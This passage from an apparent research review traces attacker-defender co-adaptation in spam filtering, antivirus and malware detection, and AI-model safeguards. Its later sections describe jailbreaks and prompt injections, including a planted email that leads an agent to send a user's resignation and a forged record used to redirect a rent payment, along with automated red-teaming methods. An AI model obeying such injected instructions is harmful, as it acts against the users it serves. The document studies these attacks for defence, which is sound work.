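Of the ten features that grew most, five concern the greeting a computer sends when it connects to a mail server. Such greetings are typical of infected home computers. A spammer can correct a badly forged message number by updating a program, but giving up a botnet of infected computers would mean sending from computers that are easy to blocklist. Some features probably survived detection because changing them would have hurt spammers more than keeping them.

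The timing doesn't always support the idea that filters made spammers abandon a technique. Pu and Webb attributed the decline of HTML tricks, which hide or break up words with formatting code, to effective filtering. Guerra and colleagues agree, citing the rules SpamAssassin added against these tricks in release 3.0.0. But the decline began at the end of 2003 and that release came out in June 2004, so it can't have started the decline, though other filters may have.

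In *Spam Construction Trends*, Irwin and Friedman (2008) repeated Pu and Webb's study using 169,274 messages that servers in South Africa received between 2003 and 2007.

| Pattern | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 48% of rules | 51% |
| Coexistence | 13% | 31% |
| Complex | 39% | 18% |

Pu and Webb hadn't published their method for sorting the rules, so Irwin and Friedman devised their own, which depends heavily on the last few months. Unless a feature fluctuated a great deal, it counted as extinct if it was missing in the final month, however common it had been before, and as coexisting if it appeared at least once in each of the last two months. Features that never appeared also counted as extinct. The replication therefore supports the existence of all three patterns, but not any particular percentage.

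Terry Sullivan had argued even earlier that spam changes slowly. In *Update from the Analysis & Characterization Group* (2003), a message to the Anti-Spam Research Group's mailing list, he described a study of about 2,500 spam messages spanning two and a half years. He found long stable periods with occasional jumps, and suggested "glacial" was a better word than "volatile".

According to Guerra and colleagues, Sullivan described each message by the SpamAssassin rules it matched, then combined the results into two measures. One stayed constant over time and held 70% of the information in the original data, while the other changed over time and held 16%. The messages apparently came from one person's collection, since Juntunen (2004) wrote on a developers' mailing list that Sullivan had analysed the spam he had saved since late 2000. The method makes spam look more stable than it is, because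 a filter's rules detect only tricks that its developers already know.

### The limits of spam traps

A change in the spam traps can look like a change in spam. Wang, Irani and Pu (2013), in *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*, followed Guenter's archive to 2013, when it held 5.1 million messages. They report that its volume spiked in 2006 because one trap accepted mail to any address at its domain. Guenter disabled this trap after 2006 because most of the messages were duplicates. Its loss may explain part of the drop in the share of spam that best matched release 3.2.0, which fell from over 65% to under 30% between 2006 and 2007.

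Even a real drop in performance doesn't prove that spammers reacted to the filter. Rules that developers fitted to the spam of 2006 would do worse in 2007 even if no spammer tried to evade SpamAssassin, because old spam campaigns end and new ones begin.

jmason.ie's *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005), by a SpamAssassin developer, follows one rule that detected a certain format in the markers between the parts of a message. The rule matched 17.5% of the developers' spam collection and no legitimate mail. It entered the public code in May 2004, and its effectiveness stayed about the same for four months. After a release included the rule in September, its effectiveness declined very slowly, and in May 2005 it still matched a good portion of spam.

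The developer concluded that most spammers weren't reacting quickly to SpamAssassin, or couldn't. He suspected that many used pirated sending programs and couldn't get updates, and that those who did adapt cared more about the filters of a large provider such as AOL. His example is only one rule, which he chose to show that successful rules can last.

We also can't tell from the archive who changed. A technique may disappear because spammers drop it, or because the spammers who used it go out of business and newcomers arrive with newer software. The game models assume that attackers learn as they do in the first case only. In the second, the population changes by selection, as with bacteria and phages.

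Finally, traps receive only some of the spam that is sent, and they don't show how much of it reaches people. Wang and colleagues found image attachments in less than 5% of the archive's spam throughout, even though other observers considered images the main trick of 2006. Spammers may have linked to images instead of attaching them, or sent image spam mostly to other addresses.

In 2003, Sullivan's group found that different people received almost the same spam, so the mail caught by a few spam traps could represent most spam. This is less true of targeted phishing, because an attacker who writes to one company's accountant has no reason to write to a trap.

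### Filters in 2025 and 2026

Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, including nearly 10 million spam messages a minute. If Gmail blocked exactly 99.9% of spam, about 14 million spam messages a day would still get through. ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning* gave the same rate years earlier, when 50–70% of the messages Gmail received were spam. At that time, Gmail held back fewer than 0.05% of messages for closer analysis, a form of quarantine.

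In late 2024, Google said in *Email scams surge over the holiday* that a new language model blocked 20% more spam. A filter that already stops 99.9% of spam can't stop 20% more of the same mail, so the two figures must measure different things. Google also said that users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the holiday season than a year earlier. User reports are closer to what people experience, though they depend on how readily people report scams.

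Virus Bulletin, which tests security products, publishes figures that don't come from the mail providers. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) reports that in the September 2026 test, Bitdefender's filter caught 99.994% of spam and 99.970% of phishing emails without blocking any legitimate mail. Nine of the ten full commercial products in the public test earned an award. For the same series in 2013, *Kaspersky Linux Mail Security VBSpam Test Results Summary* (Virus Bulletin, 2015) gives a catch rate for Kaspersky's filter of between 99.39% and 99.92% of spam.

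The number of missed messages fell from between 80 and 610 per 100,000 to six, but the products and the mail were different. Half of the products in the 2026 test also took part privately, with unpublished results, so the public figures may make filters in general look better than they are.

Răileanu and Luca describe some of the phishing emails that were hardest to block. One was a German payment reminder sent through Amazon's mail service from a domain that passed authentication. It had no attachment, and its link led to a page that checked the visitor's browser and time zone before redirecting them, so an automatic scanner might have found nothing wrong. The sender put the fraud where the filter couldn't read it, as image spammers had done with their text.

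Some filters now keep checking messages after delivery, so a message can count as delivered and still be removed before anyone reads it. In a comparison of its own product with its competitors', Microsoft (2026) calls its removal of malicious messages from inboxes an increasingly important backstop.

Spammers have also adopted language models. *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports a study by the security company Barracuda and university researchers, who estimated that AI wrote about half of spam by April 2025. Attackers also seemed to be testing which wordings got past defences. But the researchers studied messages that Barracuda had detected, so their estimate doesn't show whether AI-written spam gets through more often. The study's lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly use AI to improve their writing, not to change their strategies.

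*New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports on a $6,000 kit that automates the spammer's side of the loop by testing scam emails against spam filters and rewriting those that fail.

### Cycling, escalation or containment

Some old tricks return after defenders change their method and lose a protection they once had. In 2003, spammers were already padding their messages with words that readers couldn't see. In July 2026, Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reported more than a million phishing emails since April that used hidden text against AI-based filters. *ИИ-фильтр почты обвели вокруг пальца тем же трюком, что и в нулевых* (Antipov, 2026) relays the company's explanation that conventional filters have long exposed hidden text, but most AI-based ones treat all the text in a message alike unless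 trained not to.

Barracuda sells email filters, so it has an interest in this account. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle*, which uses more than a year of data starting in March 2024, also finds that the technique is becoming more common and is far more common in spam than in legitimate mail. But the scale is small, since Gmail blocks a million messages in about six seconds.

Spammers need more than they used to, which suggests escalation. A bulk-mailing program was once enough, but the German payment reminder required an authenticated domain, an account with a reputable mail service and a web page that could detect scanners. The cross-dating results also fit this pattern, since older releases missed most of the kinds of spam that became common later. But nobody seems to have measured how spammers' spending per message has changed, and AI has probably made spam cheaper to write.

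Bulk spam is best described as contained. The 2013 filter, at its best, let through one spam message in 1,250. The best documented filter of 2026 let through about one in 17,000, so a spammer would have to send over 13 times as many messages to reach the same number of readers.

Spam also seems to make up a smaller share of email than it once did. Wang and colleagues put the share at about 10% in 1998 and as much as 90% around 2011. In January 2026, one in three of the 3.1 billion emails that Barracuda analysed was malicious or unwanted, according to SME Channels' *AI-Powered Phishing and Stealth Email Attacks Surge Globally*. These figures come from different collections of mail, and filters weren't the only cause of the decline, since pressure on payments also cut what spammers could earn.

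Phishing is less well contained than other spam. A filter that catches 99.970% of phishing emails still lets through three in every 10,000, and a single reply from the right employee can earn the attacker enough to cover the cost of all the others.

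## Malware and antivirus software since the 1980s

A spammer can put the fraud where a filter can't read it, but a malicious program is harder to hide because it has to run eventually, and anyone watching can then see what it does. Antivirus companies took about a decade to make good use of this, and malware authors have been trying to get around it ever since.

### From signatures to emulation

The first viruses that infected files copied themselves from program to program without changing. *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) describes how the antivirus industry dealt with them. An analyst looked for a sequence of bytes, called a signature, that occurred in every copy of the virus and nowhere else, and added it to the scanner's list. The antivirus company therefore had to analyze each new virus once.

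Users had to wait for the early scanners, which read every program in full on very slow computers. Almost all viruses were smaller than 4 kilobytes and sat at the beginning or end of a file, so companies shortened the wait by having scanners search only those parts. A scanner could find most viruses by reading less than 8 kilobytes of a file. Later scanners followed a program's first instructions and searched only the code these led to.

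Virus writers responded by encrypting their viruses. Securelist's *The evolution of self-defense technologies in malware* (about 2007) names Cascade, from the late 1980s, as the first virus that tried to defend itself. Each copy of an encrypted virus uses a different key, so most of its bytes change. But the short routine that decrypts the virus stays the same, so antivirus companies used it as the signature.

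Encrypted viruses made false alarms more likely, because scanners had to recognize them by their decryption routines. Some of these routines had only 10 to 15 distinctive bytes, and a signature that short is more likely to match a harmless program by chance. Scanners therefore added a second check that tried to decrypt the virus and examine it. This often worked, because most virus writers used simple encryption. Neither the encryption nor the defenders' response to it took much extra work.

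Polymorphic viruses, which appeared about two years after Cascade, required much more work from both sides. Each carried a mutation engine, a program that writes a new decryption routine for each infection. The more complex engines could produce billions of billions of billions of different routines, so there were no fixed bytes to search for. Antivirus companies had to write a separate detection program for many of these viruses, which could take a trained researcher days or months. The detection programs also slowed down the scanner and often flagged harmless software as viruses.

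Virus writers often spent weeks or months on a good mutation engine. But according to Securelist, ready-made engines appeared two years after the first polymorphic virus, so virus writers no longer had to build their own.

A polymorphic virus has to decrypt itself before it can act, whatever its decryption routine looks like, and the decrypted body is the same in every copy. Antivirus companies therefore built scanners that run each suspicious program in an emulator, a simulated computer where it can do no harm, and regularly search the simulated memory for ordinary signatures. With this method, researchers could add a new polymorphic virus to the scanner within minutes or hours. A mutation engine still took weeks to write, but it no longer kept a virus hidden for long.

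Much of the burden now fell on users again. Most of the programs on their computers were clean, and the scanner needed a limit on how long to run each one. Nachenberg estimates that five minutes per program would catch almost all polymorphic viruses, but no user would wait that long. Stopping after 15 instructions would be fast but would miss any virus that delayed its decryption. He compares this to the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this for every other program.

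A virus could also escape detection by relying on a type of processor that the emulator didn't imitate. To prevent this, a scanner would have to run every file about 20 times, once for each major type of processor. Nachenberg thought such viruses might be no harder to write than existing ones, although they would work on fewer computers. He worked for the antivirus company Symantec, but he didn't present emulation as a complete solution.

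### Malware that checks whether someone is watching

Polymorphism became less common when criminals moved from viruses to Trojans, malicious programs that don't copy themselves. A virus needs a built-in mutation engine to disguise the copies it makes on other people's computers, but a Trojan doesn't, because its author makes every copy and can change each one before sending it out.

Trojan authors used packers, which are programs that compress other programs. People first used packers because disks were small and connections were slow. Packers also made trojans easy to disguise, because changing a single byte of the original program produces a completely different packed file.

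By 2007, antivirus companies were moving from detecting malware by what a file looks like to detecting it by what a program does, such as which files it creates and which network connections it opens. An article on Securelist, which belongs to the antivirus vendor Kaspersky, called malware "ultimately powerless" against this kind of analysis. But the article also said that some malicious programs already deleted themselves if they found that they were running in a virtual machine, which analysts often use, and predicted that such checks would become more common. The malware author in Graziano and colleagues' study, who adjusted such a check between two submissions to a public sandbox, fits that prediction.

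These checks have a drawback for attackers too, because a program that will not run in a virtual machine does not harm real victims who use one. Defenders have to make their test machines look like ordinary computers.

At least one old trick came back when people changed operating systems. In 1990, the virus Whale fed false information to antivirus programs, for example by showing them a clean version of an infected part of the disk. About ten years later, Windows rootkits used the same principle to hide files and running programs from the user. Other malware kept antivirus programs from updating by blocking access to the websites that supplied the updates.

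Securelist says that each round of this escalation left behind more sophisticated malware and heavier defences. Inventing a new disguise became harder, but ready-made engines and packers let other malware authors use existing disguises with little effort.

### Testing a detector on later malware

Researchers hoped that machine learning would recognize new malware without waiting for an analyst to find a signature. Published results looked excellent, with F1 scores of up to 0.99. The F1 score combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of malware caught):

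$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues argued in *TESSERACT* (2018) that many of these results were inflated by how researchers had set up the tests. The usual method splits a collection of files at random, so a classifier may train on malware from 2016 and then be tested on malware from 2015. It will probably have trained on at least one member of every malware family (a group of closely related programs), an advantage that a detector in use does not have.

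They proposed three rules:

1. Every training file must be older than every test file.
2. The harmless and malicious files must come from the same period. Otherwise the classifier may learn to distinguish old programs from new ones.
3. The test must contain a realistic share of malware, which they put at about 10% for Android apps.

The third rule matters because the F1 score depends on how common malware is in the test set. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 2% of harmless files. If 10% of the test files are malicious, its F1 score is 0.81. If 90% are malicious, the same classifier scores 0.89 because there are fewer harmless files to flag by mistake.

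Two well-known malware classifiers, Drebin and MaMaDroid, scored 0.91 and 0.83 when 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016 were split randomly into training and test sets. When the classifiers were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, their scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

To summarize how well a classifier holds up, they defined the area under time (AUT). If a classifier scores $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_N$ in $N$ test months, it is

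$$\text{AUT} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_{N-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}s_N}{N-1}$$

The AUT is the average height of the line that connects the monthly scores. If a classifier scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 in three successive months, its AUT is (0.45 + 0.6 + 0.25)/2, or 0.65. A classifier with a perfect score every month would have an AUT of 1.

### What new labels buy

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the study to 259,230 apps and four years of testing. They compared Drebin with DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features, and updated both in several ways. In the partial updates, an analyst labelled only the apps the classifier was least certain about that month.

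| Apps labelled each month | Labels over four years | AUT of Drebin | AUT of DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 10,052 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| All | 201,490 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Labelling 1% of the apps, about 42 a month, gave almost half the improvement that labelling all of them did. The paper cites an estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day by hand, so labelling every app would take such a company more than 52 days of work each month.

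Holding back uncertain apps for inspection was a worse trade-off. With the same training data, Drebin quarantined 29,391 apps, and its AUT rose only from 0.50 to 0.54.

Without updates, most of the decline came early. Drebin's AUT was 0.72 in the first year, 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in the third and fourth. Over all four years, the two classifiers did about equally well, which corrected a conclusion from 2018, when deep learning had seemed to age better than the other methods. In the new test, it aged better only in the first two years.

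The tests have two limits that matter for co-adaptation. First, the researchers used VirusTotal to label the apps. An app counted as malicious if at least four antivirus products flagged it and as harmless if none did, so malware that fooled every product counted as harmless. Second, the apps already existed, so their authors couldn't react to the classifiers being tested. Malware authors can react to a detector in use, so it may lose accuracy faster.

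### Less drift in Windows and PDF files

Kan and colleagues found much less drift outside Android. A classifier for Windows programs, trained on three months of files from 2017, had an AUT of 0.80 over the next 21 months. One for PDF documents had an AUT of 0.97. The researchers suggest that Windows changes more slowly than Android and that the PDF format is stable.

The PDF test lasted only ten weeks, though, which may be too short for much drift to appear. In the Windows test, most of the decline came at the start of 2018. The researchers who built that dataset had deliberately included harder-to-detect malware in the 2018 files, so some of the apparent drift resulted from their choice.

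*ADAPT* gives a second comparison, with the same type of classifier on five datasets. It also tests whether a classifier can keep up with changing malware without new labels from analysts. Each month, the current classifier labels the new files it is confident about, then trains on them and the original data. It requires less confidence to label a file malicious than to label it harmless, because malware changes more and its predictions on malware are less confident. The training data also include altered and blended examples to help prevent overconfidence.

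The table gives the share of malware that the classifier missed.

| Test files | No updates | Updates with its own labels | Updates with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android, 2013–2018 | 42.7% | 22.2% | 17.6% |
| Android, 2020–2021 | 65.6% | 56.6% | 41.2% |
| Windows, 11 months of 2018 | 11.4% | 8.7% | 10.1% |
| Windows, 6 months of 2020 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| PDF, 6 weeks of 2012 | 3.2% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

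The share of missed malware doesn't depend on how common malware is, so it allows a fairer comparison than the F1 score. By this measure, Android still looks much harder than Windows, though the Android tests also lasted longer. *Trident*'s results also suggest this, since monthly retraining helped its Windows classifier only a little.

A classifier that trains on its own verdicts can also reinforce its own mistakes. Researchers call this self-poisoning, and it occurred in tests where no attacker had planted any data. On the older Android apps, this training raised the share of harmless apps wrongly flagged from 1.0% to 2.3%. Over the whole test, the classifier caught roughly 2,800 more malicious apps and wrongly flagged roughly 2,300 more harmless ones. An older self-training method did far worse on the 2018 Windows files and ended up flagging 91.8% of the harmless ones.

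Newer work shows that good results over a few years may not last. According to *CITADEL* (2025), a leading method for choosing which files analysts should label had an F1 score of 92.4% on a seven-year Android dataset but 43% on a twelve-year one. The datasets also differ in ways other than length, so time may not explain the whole drop. Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, also find that performance clearly declined over time on a very large Android dataset. Combining several kinds of information about an app worked better over long periods than using the best single kind, but the different kinds agreed with each other less as time passed.

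Another approach is to retrain only when the data have changed. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) uses methods that detect change without any labels. One learns what most files look like and raises an alarm when the proportion of outliers changes. In the experiments, models retrained after such alarms were about as accurate as models retrained at regular intervals, and far fewer new models were required. This saves computing power, but the defender still needs labels whenever it retrains.

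### How much of the drift is evasion

Malware can change for reasons unrelated to antivirus software. *Tracking Concept Drift in Malware Families* (Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia, 2012) distinguished three kinds of change, which *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) summarizes. Malware authors fix bugs and add functions, as other programmers do; their compilers, libraries and other development software change; and they disguise their programs to avoid detection. A fourth source of drift is the arrival of new malware families.

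In *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023) looked for the causes of drift in Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They trained a classifier on the first six months and compared it with two others that had also seen half of the apps from the month being tested. One had seen both harmless and malicious apps, and the other only malicious ones. These two did about equally well, so changes in harmless apps had little to do with the decline in the first classifier's performance.

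They then looked at the five largest malware families and found that two, Dnotua and Airpush, caused most of the decline. To see which families had changed, they trained a separate classifier on the first six months of each family and tested it on the family's later members.

| Family | Later members detected |
|---|---|
| Revmob | 100% |
| Dnotua | 99% |
| Dowgin | 84% |
| Airpush | 51% |
| Kuguo | 37% |

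Dnotua hardly changed, but it caused trouble because it was absent from the first six months and became common two years later. Airpush had been in the training data from the start, but its later versions looked different.

This separates new families from changed ones, but it doesn't show why Airpush changed. The web addresses of app stores and of a common tracking service were the features that best identified the apps the original classifier had missed. A malware author might add such an address to disguise the app or to make money in a new way. The results cover only five of the 177 families in the dataset, and the researchers warn that some of the drift may come from how people collected the apps.

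The small effect of harmless apps doesn't rule out ordinary software change as a cause either. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) points out that new compilers and libraries change harmless and malicious programs alike. It says malware drifts faster because its writers also try to avoid detection. This is plausible, but the difference in speed doesn't show how much of the change is evasion.

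Chen, Zhang and colleagues asked in *Is It Overkill?* whether classifiers decline because new programs contain features that didn't exist before. They chose 20,000 features from Android apps of early 2015 and retrained a classifier on them every month until the end of 2021. It did as well as one that could also add new features each month, even though the number of different features in the data grew from about 100,000 to 3.6 million. Only about 2,100 of the original 20,000 still appeared in any app at the end. Most of the drift that mattered therefore came from changes in how harmless and malicious apps used familiar features. New features helped when the labels contained errors.

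This is mostly good news for defenders, since retraining on correct labels seems to be enough. But it is weak evidence of motive, because a malware author can combine familiar features in new ways for any of the reasons above.

Kalný and colleagues use a drop in accuracy as one sign of drift, reasoning that attackers change malware to avoid detection. A new malware family or compiler could also lower accuracy. The researchers compared several ways of measuring drift in six families of Windows malware, and none worked best for every pair of families. They also report that Singh and colleagues found no significant drift in the few families they studied.

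Researchers can say fairly well which malware families make a detector perform worse, but nobody seems to have measured how much of the drift is deliberate evasion. The best evidence of intent comes from watching malware authors respond to a verdict, as in the sandbox submissions. To measure evasion on a larger scale, researchers could give a new detector to some users and not others, and compare how quickly the malware aimed at each group changes.

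### AI on the attacker's side

Language models could make malware easier to disguise, as ready-made mutation engines did earlier. In November 2025, Google's threat researchers described PROMPTFLUX, an experimental malicious program meant to have Google's Gemini model rewrite its code. Its author had disabled the self-rewriting function, so PROMPTFLUX shows what someone was trying to build, but not how well it works.

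A malicious program that needs a company's model to rewrite itself stops changing if the company cuts off its access. An attacker who controls every copy, as Trojan writers do, can instead have a model rewrite the program before sending it out, which leaves nothing unusual in the program for a defender to find. Neither method hides what the program does when it runs, unless the model also changes that behavior.

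Little of this malware seems to have reached victims so far. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in August 2026 that 12 of 405 malware samples linked to AI, or 3%, had reached computers or other devices in actual use. The count probably misses malware that was written with AI but shows no sign of it, so it is better evidence about experimental programs like PROMPTFLUX than about programmers' everyday use of AI.

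Attackers have also begun to target the AI systems that defenders use. Cisco Talos has described malware aimed at language models that examine suspicious programs. Unlike a virtual machine, which only records what a program does, a language model also interprets what it reads, so an attacker can try to mislead it with text. A defender who lets a model decide alone is more exposed to this than one who combines its judgement with other evidence, as *Trident* does.

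## Safeguards on AI models that update against attackers

Hidden text can mislead any language model because a model receives its instructions and its data in the same form. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to help with a request its safeguards should block. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in content the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the model do what the attacker wants instead of what the user wants.

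Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and many add a guard, a separate classifier that checks the model's inputs or outputs. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026), citing work from October 2025 and other studies, notes that such defences can look strong on fixed tests but fail against attackers who adapt. In the paper's own tests of two leading models without a guard, a fixed set of injections succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. An adaptive attacker who had five attempts and could also alter the user's request succeeded 66% of the time against one model and 74% against the other.

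### Retraining a guard on a few jailbreaks

Even if some jailbreaks always get through, a developer can try to make each one useless soon after it first works. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael, et al., 2024) proposes a way to do this with very few examples. The developer watches for successful jailbreaks and gives each one to a language model, which summarizes how it works and writes similar ones for other harmful purposes. The developer then retrains the guard on these variants, together with harmless requests. The developer therefore doesn't have to wait for more examples of a new attack, as the owner of a spam filter does.

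Peng and colleagues tested this with six known kinds of jailbreak and three language models, generating 1,000 variants of each kind. After the guard had learned from one example of each kind, the attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for jailbreaks of the same kinds and more than 15 for altered versions that the guard had not seen. Text-matching rules that a language model wrote from the same examples worked well on the original jailbreaks but much less well on the altered versions.

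The retrained guard refused only slightly more harmless requests than before, partly because the researchers set its threshold to keep refusals at their original level. They had also trained the guard on harmless requests from the same collection they used for testing, so it might refuse harmless requests from other users more often.

The altered jailbreaks were ready before the guard learned anything, so no attacker adapted to the new guard. The method also assumes that the developer can recognize a successful jailbreak afterwards. If recognizing one takes a month, retraining within an hour hardly helps, because the outcome depends on the defender's total delay compared with the attacker's. Generating many examples from one request also multiplies any mistake in its label. If an attacker got the developer to label a harmless request as a jailbreak, the guard could train on 1,000 similar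 harmless requests, so limits on untrusted data are especially important here.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a loop that can run without waiting for real attackers. Atlas is a web browser with an AI agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI built an attacker from a language model and trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

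OpenAI's attacker can test drafts in a simulator before choosing an attack. The simulator returns everything the agent would have done and the reasoning behind it. Outside attackers don't see that reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker gets much better feedback. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

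OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacks that work and releases the new version. It had released such a version to all Atlas users by December 2025. Engineers also use the records of successful attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards, and they can add techniques seen in real attacks to the same loop.

This would eliminate the first of the four phases described by Facebook's engineers, the one in which an attack runs unnoticed, for every attack that OpenAI finds before anyone else does. OpenAI reports that its attacker found strategies absent from its human testing and from outside reports. But the announcement does not include attack success rates from before and after the update. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

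*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes a much larger version of the attacker, which OpenAI trained with about as much computing power as some of its largest reinforcement learning runs. In each training round, the attacker gets a harmful goal and may change a limited part of what the defender reads, such as one search result. It gets no reward for an attack that a real attacker could not carry out. The defender gets a reward for resisting the attack and for finishing its original task. The attacker faces many different defenders so that it learns to look for each one's weaknesses.

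GPT-Red found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, and found more than human testers did. OpenAI used GPT-Red's predecessors to train each production model since GPT-5.2, and GPT-Red itself to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues still call robustness "far from solved".

### A game that is safe at equilibrium

OpenAI trains the attacker and the defenders as separate models. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a method in which one model plays both sides. As the attacker, the model rewrites a request, either disguising a harmful one or making a harmless one look harmful. As the defender, it answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A separate judge model decides which side won. The attacker wins by getting a harmful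 answer or by getting the defender to refuse a harmless request, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

The theory behind the method uses a simpler zero-sum game. The attacker's strategy $\pi_A$ chooses a prompt $y$, and the defender's strategy $\pi_D$ gives an answer $\pi_D(y)$. The judge's score $r$ is −1 for an unsafe answer and between 0 and 1 for a safe one, with 0 for a plain refusal. The defender tries to raise the expected score and the attacker tries to lower it:

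$$\min_{\pi_A}\ \max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_A}\big[r(y, \pi_D(y))\big]$$

Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every possible prompt safely. If some prompt got an unsafe answer, an attacker who always sent it would bring the score down to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the score at equilibrium would also be −1. But the defender could then raise it to 0 by refusing everything, so this would not be an equilibrium.

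The theorem doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues state, and the results on cycling give reason to doubt that it does. "Safe" also means only that the judge model classifies the answer as safe.

Another gap between the theorem and the training is that the proof relies on the defender being able to refuse everything, but requirements such as answering harmless requests rule this out. Liu and colleagues treat these requirements as limits on the strategies each side may use, and say that the theorem still applies within those limits. The proof would then need a different fallback that is both allowed and always safe, such as refusing exactly the harmful requests, and nobody knows how to train a model to do that reliably.

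The experiments compared self-play with ordinary training on a fixed set of attacks. The table shows results for the largest model, which has 14 billion parameters.

| | Before training | Trained on fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, WildJailbreak test | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Successful attacks, WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| Successful attacks, widely shared jailbreaks | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
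| Refusals of harmless requests that look harmful | 0.8% | 1.2% | 3.1% |

Self-play made the model safer on two of the three attack collections, but it also led to more refusals of harmless requests. It lowered the success rates of two automated attackers that had played no part in training, from 21.8% to 10.8% and from 17.0% to 10.5%. A third, which plans its approach over several turns of conversation, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

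### Refusals that inform the attacker

When a guard blocks an AI agent's action, the agent needs to know why so it can still finish the user's task. But an attacker who can read the exchange learns the reason too. Man and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to adjust a rent payment according to a notice from the landlord. An attacker has added a line to the notice telling the agent to pay the rent into a different account.

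If the guard's refusal gives no reason, the agent gives up and the rent stays at the old amount. If the refusal includes the rule that a new recipient must appear in at least two payment records, the attacker can forge a second record. It is safer for the refusal to state that the user asked to change the amount, not the recipient. The agent can then correct the payment without revealing to the attacker what condition to satisfy.

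FORK trains a guard to write messages like this. The attacker and the guard each have a set of plain-language instructions, which other language models revise after each round. The underlying models don't change. Training used 65 pairs of tasks, one with a harmless goal and one with a harmful goal in the same setting, so the guard couldn't do well by blocking everything that looked suspicious.

In one comparison, 30.3% of attacks succeeded against an untrained guard that always gave the same refusal, and 39.3% succeeded when the untrained guard explained its refusals. With FORK, 31.1% of attacks succeeded against the trained guard, almost as few as with the fixed refusal. The agent also completed considerably more legitimate tasks while under attack, 68.4% compared with 58.6% with the fixed refusal. The same conflict between security and usefulness arises when mail servers give spammers false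 replies.

This worked only when the attacker saw the guard's messages during training. When Man and colleagues hid them, the attack success rate in the later test rose to 39.5%.

### Past opponents and stronger teachers

Like PSRO, FORK chooses its training opponents from an equilibrium mixture of past versions. When Man and colleagues trained against only the latest opponent, the attack success rate rose from 31.1% to 36.2%. The increase agrees with the experiments on Core War programs, but each figure comes from a single training run, so chance may explain part of the difference.

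*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also keeps past versions of both sides. The defender is an agent that uses tools for tasks such as shopping and banking, and the attacker hides instructions in what the tools return. The attacker can try several times during one task and change its approach after seeing how the agent reacts. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded after different kinds of training.

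| Training of the defender | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 41.3% |
| Against fixed attacks | 31.0% |
| Against an attacker that also learns | 28.1% |
| The same, with past opponents on both sides | 25.8% |
| The same, followed by imitation of stronger models | 0.2% |

After co-training alone, about a quarter of attacks still succeeded. Most of the improvement came from the last step, in which Zhang and colleagues ran the trained attackers against two stronger models. They kept the runs in which these models completed the task safely and trained the defender to imitate those runs.

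In a separate comparison, a defender without co-training that imitated the stronger models under fixed attacks still fell for 15.0% of the test attacks. The rate was 6.0% when the examples came from runs against the co-trained attackers, and 0.25% when the defender had also been co-trained first. Co-training therefore helped partly by producing difficult attacks for the stronger models to demonstrate on. A laboratory whose own model is already the strongest would have no better model to imitate.

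### Where the gains level off

Most of FORK's improvement came in the first two of its four rounds. Averaged over all versions of the attacker, the attack success rate on the training tasks fell from 51.0% to 36.5% after the guard's first update and to 32.7% after its second. Later updates didn't lower it further. Against the guard it faced, each later version of the attacker still succeeded on one to three more of the 65 tasks than the version before. Man and colleagues chose the guard from the second update for their final tests.

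*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes a defender that learns while it is in use, without retraining the model. After each task, a judge model decides whether an attack succeeded. If one did, the system writes a security policy that describes the warning signs and the right response, and stores it in a library. For each new request, the system finds the most relevant policies and adds them to the model's instructions.

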